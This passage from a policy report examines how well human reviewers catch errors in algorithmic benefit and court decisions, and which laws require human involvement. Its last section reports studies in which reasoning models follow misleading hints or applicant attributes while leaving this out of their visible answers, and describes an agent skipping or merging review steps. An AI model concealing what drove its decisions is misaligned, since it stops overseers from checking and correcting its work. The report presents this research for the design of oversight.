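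These results also give rough catch and false overturn rates. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants' 58% accuracy there is also their catch rate. Guessing would have caught half the errors, because there were only two possible answers. In the first block, the AI alone would have been right in 432 of 480 decisions and the participants were right in 391, so they changed at least 41 correct recommendations, or 9.5%. If they also caught 58% of the errors in that block, they changed about 16% of the correct recommendations, and their review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time.

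The trial has several weaknesses as a guide to ordinary work. All participants heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The mismatched pictures may have confused people as well as warned them, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the wrong recommendations. Participants also had no patient to examine and little other information. On the other hand, the AI failed far more dramatically than most software would. If the error rate in income assessments rose from 4% to 10%, officers would have much less reason to suspect a problem.

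All these medical tasks are more like the income assessment than like fact extraction, where an officer can check the result against a document. Officers might therefore catch a much larger share of misread figures and overturn correct ones much less often, but a council would need to measure both.

### Bail judges who override scores

Judges in real courts often reject an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released, and recommended release or detention. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

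Those overrides are hard to judge because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues used the defendants other judges had released to estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had decided whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being more lenient.

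Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges were similar to the rest in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

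A randomised trial of a different algorithm had different results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes it as the first such trial in real courts. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates in predicting reoffending weren't significantly different from those of judges who didn't see them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an analysis of the trial, found that when the recommendations differed from the judges' decisions, they tended to be harsher. The algorithm alone also made more classification errors than judges alone, so the judges in this court had good reason to override it.

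*Man and machine* concludes that the evidence from courts doesn't suggest over-reliance. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, software recommendations influenced judges less over time. This challenges the idea that officials always end up accepting them, although most of the research covers a few tools in American courts. The evidence also doesn't show that officials override the recommendations that are wrong.

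A council would have to check that for each officer separately. If a few are much better than the others, as in Angelova and colleagues' study, the council could give them more of the doubtful claims and find out what they look at.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Governments often let an algorithm influence important decisions on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a decision, such as a judge's choice to follow a risk score, not broader public control over which algorithms a government uses.

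According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them. Green also argues that because the policies are based on the assumption that people can, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can pass the blame to that reviewer.

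Suppose a council is considering software that assesses income wrongly in 10% of claims. It accepts the software because it expects officers to correct 60% of the errors, leaving 4% of claims wrong. If the officers correct only 20%, as the least experienced mammogram readers did, 8% of claims stay wrong, plus any correct assessments that officers wrongly overturn. The council might have rejected the software if it had known this. In that case, relying on human review made the outcome worse, even though officers corrected some errors.

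Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency explain in writing why it is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review the explanation, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, a human reviewer wouldn't make it acceptable. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms, or to remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide alone.

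The later experiments partly support Green's first argument. The participants in the heart-sound experiment were unreliable, but they corrected 58% of the errors when every recommendation was wrong. A council whose software failed that badly would be better off with such reviewers than with none, and better off still with officers who worked without the software. Green's second argument is about how institutions behave, so tests of individual reviewers can't settle it.

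Some financial regulators have similar doubts. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. According to Computer Weekly, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, also said that relying on a person for every action an AI agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". These judgements concern how to supervise firms, and the officials could hold them even if reviewers caught most errors.

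### Other reasons to keep a reviewer

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that, besides catching errors, people in automated systems can provide accountability, give those affected a hearing, and help a system withstand failures. A poor catch rate alone is therefore not enough reason to remove the reviewer. But each purpose requires different things of the reviewer, and quickly approving the model's recommendation may not serve any of them.

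Accountability requires someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. This is fair only if that person can also change the decision. Otherwise, as Green warns, the officer who signs off takes the blame for software that other people chose. The officer may also have reasons to agree with the software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Benefits officers would face a similar pressure if they had to justify every disagreement in writing but never an agreement. The council could require a short reason for both.

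A hearing lets the claimant explain the facts to someone who can act on them. The warehouse worker could say that the December wages included Christmas overtime. The council might value hearings even if they never changed an award, because they let claimants respond to decisions that affect their homes. But the hearing has to happen before the refusal, and the officer needs the authority to reopen the income assessment. Whether the law treats such an officer as meaningfully involved is a separate question.

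Resistance to failure means that people can notice when the whole system goes wrong and keep the service running without it. Few participants in the heart-sound trial recognised even a complete failure, so there is little reason to expect individual reviewers to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better able to detect such problems because they can monitor results across many patients.

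The same is true of a council. Suppose the software normally recommends refusing 20% of claims, and a fault raises this to 26%. An officer who handles 25 claims a week would see six or seven refusals instead of five, which could easily be chance. A manager looking at 1,000 claims would see 260 instead of 200, which is almost certainly not chance. The manager can notice the fault, but the council still needs officers who have kept the skill to assess claims manually while someone repairs the software.

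### Ways to improve the catch rate

Researchers have tested some ways of making reviewers more effective much more than others. Giving reviewers independent evidence has the clearest support, because clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. For a benefits officer, such evidence could be eight more weeks of payslips or a phone call to the employer. A summary by the same model would add little. But more information isn't always enough. The bail judges all had information the algorithm lacked, and most used it badly.

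Asking for the reviewer's view first has mixed support. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, but it didn't help in the heart-sound trial. Asking first still lets the council compare officers' first and final answers to see whether they are abandoning correct judgements. It may also help officers keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, though it takes more time per case.

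Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In their 2026 update, people gained more from the AI when it explained its output and when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The result on dividing the task would favour having officers assess irregular wages themselves instead of checking everything the software does. Both 2026 results are only associations, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

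More time should help, as Lijo's model of checking assumes, but neither the mammogram study nor the heart-sound trial tested different time limits. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and still missed 42% of the errors in the last block. Extra time is more likely to help an officer who hasn't yet found a misread figure than one who has found the right answer and then lost confidence in it.

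Albright's study and the research on malpractice suggest that reviewers respond to the consequences of disagreeing, but neither shows that giving reviewers more authority leads them to catch a larger share of errors. A council could test this by letting some officers overturn an assessment themselves and requiring others to get a manager's approval, then comparing how many errors each group corrects.

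Planted errors are deliberate mistakes that a council adds to the queue to see whether officers find them. The mammogram and heart-sound experiments show that planted errors can measure the catch rate. They don't show whether planted errors keep reviewers alert, because neither experiment compared reviewers who expected them with reviewers who didn't. In a related study of training, Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that letting people experience a failure of the automation during training affected how they later worked with the automation.

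A council that tried this would need a fair number of planted errors. If officers found 30 out of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. If they found the same share of 200, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. A rent of £6,000 instead of £600 is much easier to spot than five weeks of overtime classed as stable income, so a test made up of obvious errors would make the officers look much better than they are.

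To measure false overturns, the council also needs claims that the software got right. If officers wrongly change about 2% of them, the council would need roughly 750 such claims to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. It can use ordinary claims if a second officer has assessed them separately. It must remove the planted errors before any letters go out.

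## Which steps does the law reserve for a person?

Many laws entitle people to human involvement however accurate the software is, so a council may have to keep officers reviewing decisions even if they catch few errors. Few of these laws specify which step needs a person. Most attach duties to "the decision", to a score that influences it or to a refusal, and the organisation has to work out which part of its process that is.

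Only UK law would govern a British housing-benefit claim. For a claim with the same five steps in Germany, Canada or Colorado, the law could require a person at a different step, or only after a refusal.

### Which step counts as the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. Such decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

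Both refusing and awarding housing benefit have legal effects, so Article 22 clearly applies if software carries out all five steps. If an officer approves the recommendation, the council might argue that a person took the decision and the software only prepared it.

The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in December 2023, in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case,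 banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain to the applicant how it had calculated the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know.

Under the judgment, a private company's assessment of claimants' incomes could count as the decision if a council nearly always followed it. The judgment is harder to apply when the council runs the software itself, because the same kind of gap does not arise when one organisation holds the payslips and the assessment and issues the refusal. But the Court said that "decision" can cover several kinds of act, so a claimant could argue that "income is stable" is already a decision if it almost always leads to a refusal.

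In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official used a template system to produce a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt without paying further interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter wasn't a decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. On that view, a letter sent by software may not be a decision if nobody has considered the case. The third judge objected that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

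### Colorado's presumption of influence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies even when software does not make the decision alone. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, a home or a public benefit. An output has material influence if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the governor signed the bill in May 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

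It is hard to prove that a score changed someone's mind, so the Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November, start from a presumption. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the rules presume the technology materially influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision. The presumption applies even if a person made the final decision.

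In one example from the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the work-sample review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

The evidence has to be about the person who made the decision. Staney lists evidence that this person independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, had enough time and authority to do so, and had expertise in the subject. An employer can also point to a decision that went against the output.

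Treating disagreements as evidence of human review could encourage recruiters to overturn accurate scores, because a recruiter who agrees with a score produces no such evidence. Employers would do better to record what the recruiter read.

The adopted list resembles one of two versions in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August. That version focused on whether the decision-maker had analysed other information and had the knowledge and authority to act on it. The other version would have treated any more than trifling effect as influence, and would have accepted a judgement recorded before the decision-maker saw the output as rebuttal evidence. Recording a judgement first is still useful under the adopted rules. If an officer records a claimant's income from the payslips before opening the model's assessment, the council has dated evidence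 of independent work.

Business groups objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) urged the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow it to the statute's wording. The objection has some merit, because the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, and an output can appear on someone's screen without affecting the decision. But the employer knows what its recruiter read and the rejected applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence.

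For a benefit claim, the presumption would apply to both the assessment and the recommendation. "Income is stable" is a classification of the claimant, and an officer who sees it before deciding has reviewed it. It is less clear whether a public council would have to comply. The law covers eligibility for public benefits, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", which fits a private contractor that processes claims better than it fits a public authority.

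Even when the law covers a technology, it doesn't require a person to approve the decision. An organisation may let the software refuse an applicant by itself if the organisation gives notice beforehand, explains an adverse outcome within 30 days and offers human review on request. Rebutting the presumption removes these duties because the technology then no longer counts as covered.

Staney reports that a court order has suspended the state's enforcement of the law until two weeks after the judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI. Even without the order, only the Attorney General could bring a case, and organisations would have 60 days to correct a violation.

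### Which steps are exempt?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI as high-risk. Annex III to the Act lists them, and they include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data or sorting them into categories.
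- It improves something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or translating files.

A tool that only collects documents and copies out wages would probably be exempt, but a tool that assesses income would not. The exemption never applies to profiling, which EU law defines as automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation. Judging whether someone's wages are stable fits that definition closely.

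The Act exempts whole systems rather than individual steps. If a council buys one language-model system to handle claims from reading the payslip to writing the letter, the system's purpose is to evaluate eligibility, so all of it is high-risk, including the part that reads payslips. A council that bought a separate tool to read payslips could keep that tool outside the high-risk rules, even if its officers did the same work as those in the first council.

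Software that only applies rules written by people generally isn't AI under the Act. The rule-checker in Norfolk's crisis fund could therefore fall outside an AI law, but a decision it made alone would still be an automated decision under the GDPR, which applies to formulas and neural networks alike.

Article 14 requires the designers of a high-risk system to enable people to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each refusal or to carry out the check after the assessment. The Act is specific only about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone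 acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Article 14 therefore won't bind a benefits authority until December 2027, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies now.

Colorado exempts some of the same work. The state legislature excluded tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. It also excluded communicating decisions, as well as narrow data-processing tasks that neither generate an inference about a person nor materially influence the decision. Sending the letter is therefore exempt if someone has already decided the claim, even though this step has the most immediate effect on the claimant.

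Whether these exemptions cover extraction depends heavily on what happens later. A misread bank balance can decide the claim, even though copying the balance looks like a narrow data-processing task. Colorado's exemption for such tasks excludes anything that materially influences the decision, and the EU's requires that the system pose no significant risk. An organisation that classifies a step by its name, such as "document processing", could misclassify it under both laws. The transfer from the claimant's sister is easier to classify because treating it as income is an inference.

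Document collection can also lose its exemption if the software closes a claim because a payslip is missing. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposes that organisations tell people when missing information caused an adverse outcome and what else they would need to supply.

### What counts as real involvement?

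Since February 2026 the UK has had its own version of the restriction on automated decisions, in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. It permits most of what the EU version prohibits. A council may let software take a significant decision alone, provided the council tells the claimant about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards cover awards as well as refusals, so they would apply to an automatic award like Norfolk's.

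The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. Software may take a significant decision alone on the basis of such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A claim that includes evidence of a disability could therefore need a person when an otherwise identical claim wouldn't.

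Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act that introduced the article doesn't define that phrase. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision when judging whether involvement is meaningful, and it lets the government specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

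Guidance fills some of the gap. In 2018 the EU's data-protection authorities wrote that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't escape the law by having someone routinely apply the software's results.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gave two examples in guidance on the earlier version of the law. If a system calculates a factory worker's pay directly from monitored productivity, the decision is automated. If a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness and a manager reviews the records before issuing a warning, the decision is not automated. A benefits officer's review is comparable to the manager's only if the officer reads the records as well as the flag.

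Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered the same question in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the mere presence of a person is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the software's output. Its report makes recommendations to the government and doesn't change the law. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available.

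That kind of independence is hard to achieve. Doctors in the heart-sound trial gave their own answers first and still abandoned correct ones after they saw the AI's. None of these legal tests measures what share of the model's errors a reviewer catches, so a trained officer with full authority could meet them all and still miss most of the errors.

Two American states have put tests for human involvement into binding rules. Under California's privacy regulations, a person is involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If all three conditions hold, the technology falls outside the state's rules for automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027 and don't cover public benefits.

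Under Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review", the reviewer must be trained for the review and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, not default to the system's output, and have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. According to Staney, the adopted rules add that AI may not assist in the review.

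The tests have different legal effects. In California and the UK, a decision is exempt from the rules on automated decisions if a person's involvement meets the test, so a California employer wants proof that its recruiter met it on every application. Colorado's test describes the review that a refused applicant can request afterwards, so an employer whose technology is covered needs a reviewer who can meet it on request.

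Human review can satisfy UK law only if it is part of making the decision, so checking a sample afterwards doesn't count, however careful the check is. Escalation counts only for the claims that reach an officer. Signing off a batch because the total looks normal is unlikely to count for any single claim, since nobody has considered the claims individually.

In the warehouse worker's case, an officer who approves "refuse, income above the limit" after reading the model's summary for two minutes probably fails all of these tests. An officer who opens the payslips, sees the December overtime and can choose a different period should pass them. Both officers review the case at the same step, after the recommendation, but the law treats them differently because of the evidence they use.

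### Duties that grow with the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets in advance how much of a federal government decision can be automated, based on the decision's impact. It sorts systems into four levels, from Level I for decisions with minor, brief and reversible effects to Level IV for those with severe and irreversible effects. At Levels I and II, the software may decide without a person's direct involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must also define where people take part earlier in the process.

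A department determines a system's level with a questionnaire that assigns points for risk. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, such as consultation and data checks, the questionnaire reduces the risk score by 15%. Level III starts just above 50% of the available risk points, so a system at 55% could drop to Level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision. Better safeguards may justify the lower level, but they don't make an eviction easier to reverse, and a points total can hide that, as it did in the eighteen-criteria method of Irons and colleagues.

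If a federal department ran the housing-benefit scheme and the system scored Level III on the questionnaire, an official would have to make the final decision on every claim, including awards to people with steady wages, where review did more damage than good in the calculations for unequal harms. Because the level is set for the whole system and not for each claim, Canada's rule is simple to audit, but it also requires officers to decide cases that don't need them.

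### Duties that apply only to refusals

In several American states, health insurers must have a clinician make any decision to refuse treatment, but not to approve it. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that judgement and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Federal rules for private Medicare plans require a suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

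These laws require a person at the recommendation stage, but only when the recommendation is negative. California also specifies what the clinician must consider, so in practice the clinician has to reassess the case. The requirement doesn't cover rejections that need no medical judgement, so an insurer's software can still reject a claim because the patient's cover has lapsed.

A benefits law on the same pattern would require a person to make any refusal that rests on the assessment of income, but let the software refuse claimants whose savings exceed £16,000. A person would decide the warehouse worker's case, while the software could still refuse the claimant whose savings of £1,940 were recorded as £19,400, although that refusal is just as wrong and much easier to correct.

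Colorado also protects people only against adverse outcomes, but its protections apply after the decision. The state's August draft gives an example similar to housing benefit. An organisation uses software to help decide who receives a grant towards the costs of buying a home, and an employee reviews the result. The organisation refuses an applicant because the software put their income above the $75,000 limit. Even though an employee reviewed the result, the organisation must still explain the refusal, and its letter must give the income limit as the reason.

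A partial award can also be an adverse outcome. In another example from the draft, a student who applied for a full scholarship receives half the tuition and nothing for room and board, and the school must send the same kind of explanation. The council might also have to send one if it reduced the warehouse worker's award because it counted overtime as regular pay.

The draft would also have required organisations to identify any inference behind an adverse outcome and the data used to make it. The warehouse worker's letter would have had to state that the software had classified the income as stable based on five weeks of payslips, which is the information a claimant needs to object.

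Under the Act, people can have wrong facts corrected, such as a figure on a payslip, but not opinions, predictions or scores. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the draft rules would have made employers suspend an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected wrong data. A claimant whose bank balance was misread could ask for a correction. The warehouse worker, whose figures are all correct, would have to request human review instead, which organisations need to offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Staney gives the adopted time limits as ten days to confirm such a request and 45 to finish the review, by which time a tenant already behind with the rent could be in serious trouble.

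Protecting people only against refusals is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a wrong refusal did ten times as much harm as a wrong award. But it also lets errors in the claimant's favour accumulate. Councils can often recover overpaid housing benefit, so an unchecked award can become a debt for the claimant a year later.

### Can software exercise a discretionary power?

Some laws give an official discretion, a choice between several lawful outcomes, and lawyers have long doubted that a machine can make that choice. Section 35a of Germany's general law on administrative procedure reflects this doubt. It lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Within that margin, the courts accept the authority's own evaluation, as they do with the marking of an examination.

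This rule corresponds to decision structure but draws the line in a slightly different place. Choosing a period for the warehouse worker's wages takes judgement, but German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague term means and whether an official applied it correctly. A vague rule therefore doesn't by itself give the authority a margin of appreciation, so section 35a doesn't reserve every step that needs judgement for a person.

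Germany has a separate rule for social benefits that suits the warehouse worker better. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows a fully automatic decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts the claimant has stated that the automatic process would miss. If the worker writes "December includes Christmas overtime" in a free-text box, the authority can't ignore the note just because the software reads only the wage column. The law therefore requires a form of escalation but leaves the authority to recognise which claims need it.

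English courts reach a similar result without mentioning computers. In the *British Oxygen* case of 1970, a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. A company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders, at about £20 each, challenged the policy. The House of Lords allowed the policy, but only if the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. On that basis, a council with a discretionary hardship fund could probably apply fixed rules to ordinary applications, but it would need a way to send unusual ones to someone who can depart from the rules.

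The case against automating discretion was stronger when software could only apply fixed rules. A language model can read a letter about unusual circumstances and respond to it. But that may not count as listening in the legal sense, because Parliament gave the power to the council, and somebody there must be able to explain and answer for how it was used.

### The warehouse worker's claim under each rule

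The table applies each rule to a refusal based on the model's judgement that the worker's income is stable. It includes the health-insurance and Canadian rules as if they covered housing benefit.

| Rule | Step it attaches to | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The final decision, and possibly the assessment if the refusal depends heavily on it | Take a real part before the refusal, unless an exception applies |
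| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The final decision | Intervene if the claimant asks; take part beforehand only for some claims with sensitive data |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The whole system, unless it only does exempt work | Oversee it, with the ability to override; no fixed step |
| Colorado | Any output that materially influences the decision, here the assessment and recommendation | Review the refusal on request, without AI |
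| Canada, Level III or IV | The final decision, whether award or refusal | Make it |
| California's rule for health insurers | The judgement behind a refusal | Make it, from the individual's records |
| German benefits law | Any claim with circumstances that call for an official | Handle that claim |

None of these rules requires a person to check extraction for its own sake. The law mostly leaves that check to the organisation, or to a claimant who notices a wrong figure.

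They also don't necessarily favour the cheapest place for a review, which in the three-step example was straight after the assessment. A council might therefore have an officer settle the worker's income and let the software do the rest. The Information Commissioner's Office warned, in guidance on the earlier UK law, that a process can still be solely automated if a person supplies the data and a system then makes the decision. The council could reply that the officer did much more than supply data, since the choice between £260 and £205 settles the claim. SCHUFA gives that reply some support, because the Court looked for the point at which the outcome was effectively determined.

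The council can avoid the argument by having the officer who assessed the income also confirm any refusal that follows from it. A person has then taken part in both steps, and the second check needs little extra reading because the officer already knows the payslips.

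## What changes when the model makes its own intermediate judgements?

The calculations for a chain of steps assumed that a designer had listed the steps, that the council knew how often each one went wrong, and that an officer could inspect each one's output. A language model that works through a claim by itself weakens all three assumptions, because it makes intermediate judgements that nobody listed.

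Suppose a cleaner earns £230 a week and started her job nine weeks ago. Before a holiday, her employer paid two weeks' wages together, so her last five weekly bank credits are £230, £230, £460, £0 and £230. The words "holiday pay in advance" on her payslips explain the £460 and the £0. The model has both the payslips and the bank statement, but it reads only the statement and writes "income: unstable" in its notes. The council requires thirteen weeks of payslips from anyone with unstable income, and the cleaner has only nine, so the model recommends closing her claim.

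The model then drafts the summary for the officer, which states that her income is unstable, that the rules require thirteen payslips and that she has nine. The only error is the label "unstable"; the rule exists, the count is correct, and the recommendation follows from them. The officer has little reason to doubt the label, because the same model picked the evidence, drew the conclusion and described the result.

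### How a judgement turns into a label

Deciding whether someone's wages fluctuate has little structure. Once the model has written "unstable", the next step follows a fixed rule, which is to ask for thirteen payslips. A council that rates this next step will correctly call it well defined, and may conclude that the whole process mostly follows rules. But the label doesn't show how uncertain the judgement was. A claimant whose pay varies slightly can get the same label as one whose pay doubles every other week, and so can the cleaner, whose pay doesn't vary at all. The council therefore has to rate structure at the step where the model creates the label, and ask whether anyone can state what evidence would have led to the other label.

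A label can also settle the outcome unnoticed. "Income: unstable" closed the cleaner's claim, even though it looks like a note on the file. A low credit score could likewise effectively decide a loan in the SCHUFA case. Nobody rated the label's stakes because it wasn't on the designer's list of steps. If it stays on file, the model may also start from it when the cleaner applies again next year.

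Designers often connect models to other software with no human step in between. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* covers 6,003 public workflows on the n8n platform. Language models were most often placed between two pieces of ordinary program logic (27% of cases), such as a filter before the model and an if-then rule after it. In 68.3% of the workflows, a model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, without a human step. The output passed through program logic first in 41.8% of workflows and went directly to the service in 26.5%. Only 2.8% had a human approval step between the model and the service.

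A company that uses one of these designs may add an approval. Many public workflows are also examples or tutorials, and the most common task was writing text, which is usually less serious than deciding a claim. The researchers counted a workflow as having an approval if even one route included one, which was generous, but they ignored vague words such as "review" in step names, which was strict.

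The invoice workflow described earlier had unusually thorough checks, but they couldn't have caught the cleaner's problem. The workflow's model receives only text that another program has extracted from the invoice image, and no later automatic step compares the amount with the original. A plausible wrong amount could therefore pass every automatic check.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

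Many current models write out their working before they answer. An officer who could read it might notice that the model used only the bank statement. This helps if the working includes what influenced the answer, and if the officer sees the working as well as the summary.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested both conditions on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each paired with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. For the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hint's wrong answer, Young searched the working and the visible answer for words that referred to the hint.

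| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working and answer | 32.4% |
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of the cases. The hint most like the cleaner's claim was a statement about the model's own earlier answer. In 72.2% of the cases where models followed that hint, it appeared in the working but not in the answer. If a benefits model behaves similarly, its summary will often omit that it relied on a label from an earlier step or an earlier claim. A council would have to test its own model, though, because the share of cases with a mention only in the working ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another.

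A word search is a crude measure because a model can use the word "previously" without admitting any influence, or describe the hint in words the search doesn't include. Results in this field depend on the choice of measure. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, one automated method rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, meaning it acknowledged the hint's influence, and another rated 82.6% as faithful.

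Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to those a council makes. They had seven models approve or reject applications for loans, jobs and university places. They made two versions of each case that differed in one attribute, such as religion or fluency in Spanish. They then counted how often the decision changed and checked whether the model's reasoning gave that attribute as a reason.

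In the loan task, one model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An officer who read either file alone would have found a sensible explanation. Models did cite many other attributes that affected their decisions, so such omissions are common but not universal.

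Written reasoning is therefore more useful to an officer when it reveals a mistake than when it doesn't. If the notes mention only the bank statement, the officer knows to open the payslips. But even when the notes look sound, the label may have depended on something they omit.

### Steps that merge, disappear or appear

An agent chooses its own order of work, so a plan to review certain steps can fail even when the agent follows every instruction. In the cleaner's claim, the agent read the bank credits and labelled the income in a single action, so an officer had no chance to check the figures in between. It also skipped the step of reading the payslips. On another claim it might add a step, such as comparing the claimant's spending with their declared income and noting "possible undeclared earnings". No officer would be assigned to check that judgement because the designers hadn't planned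 for it.

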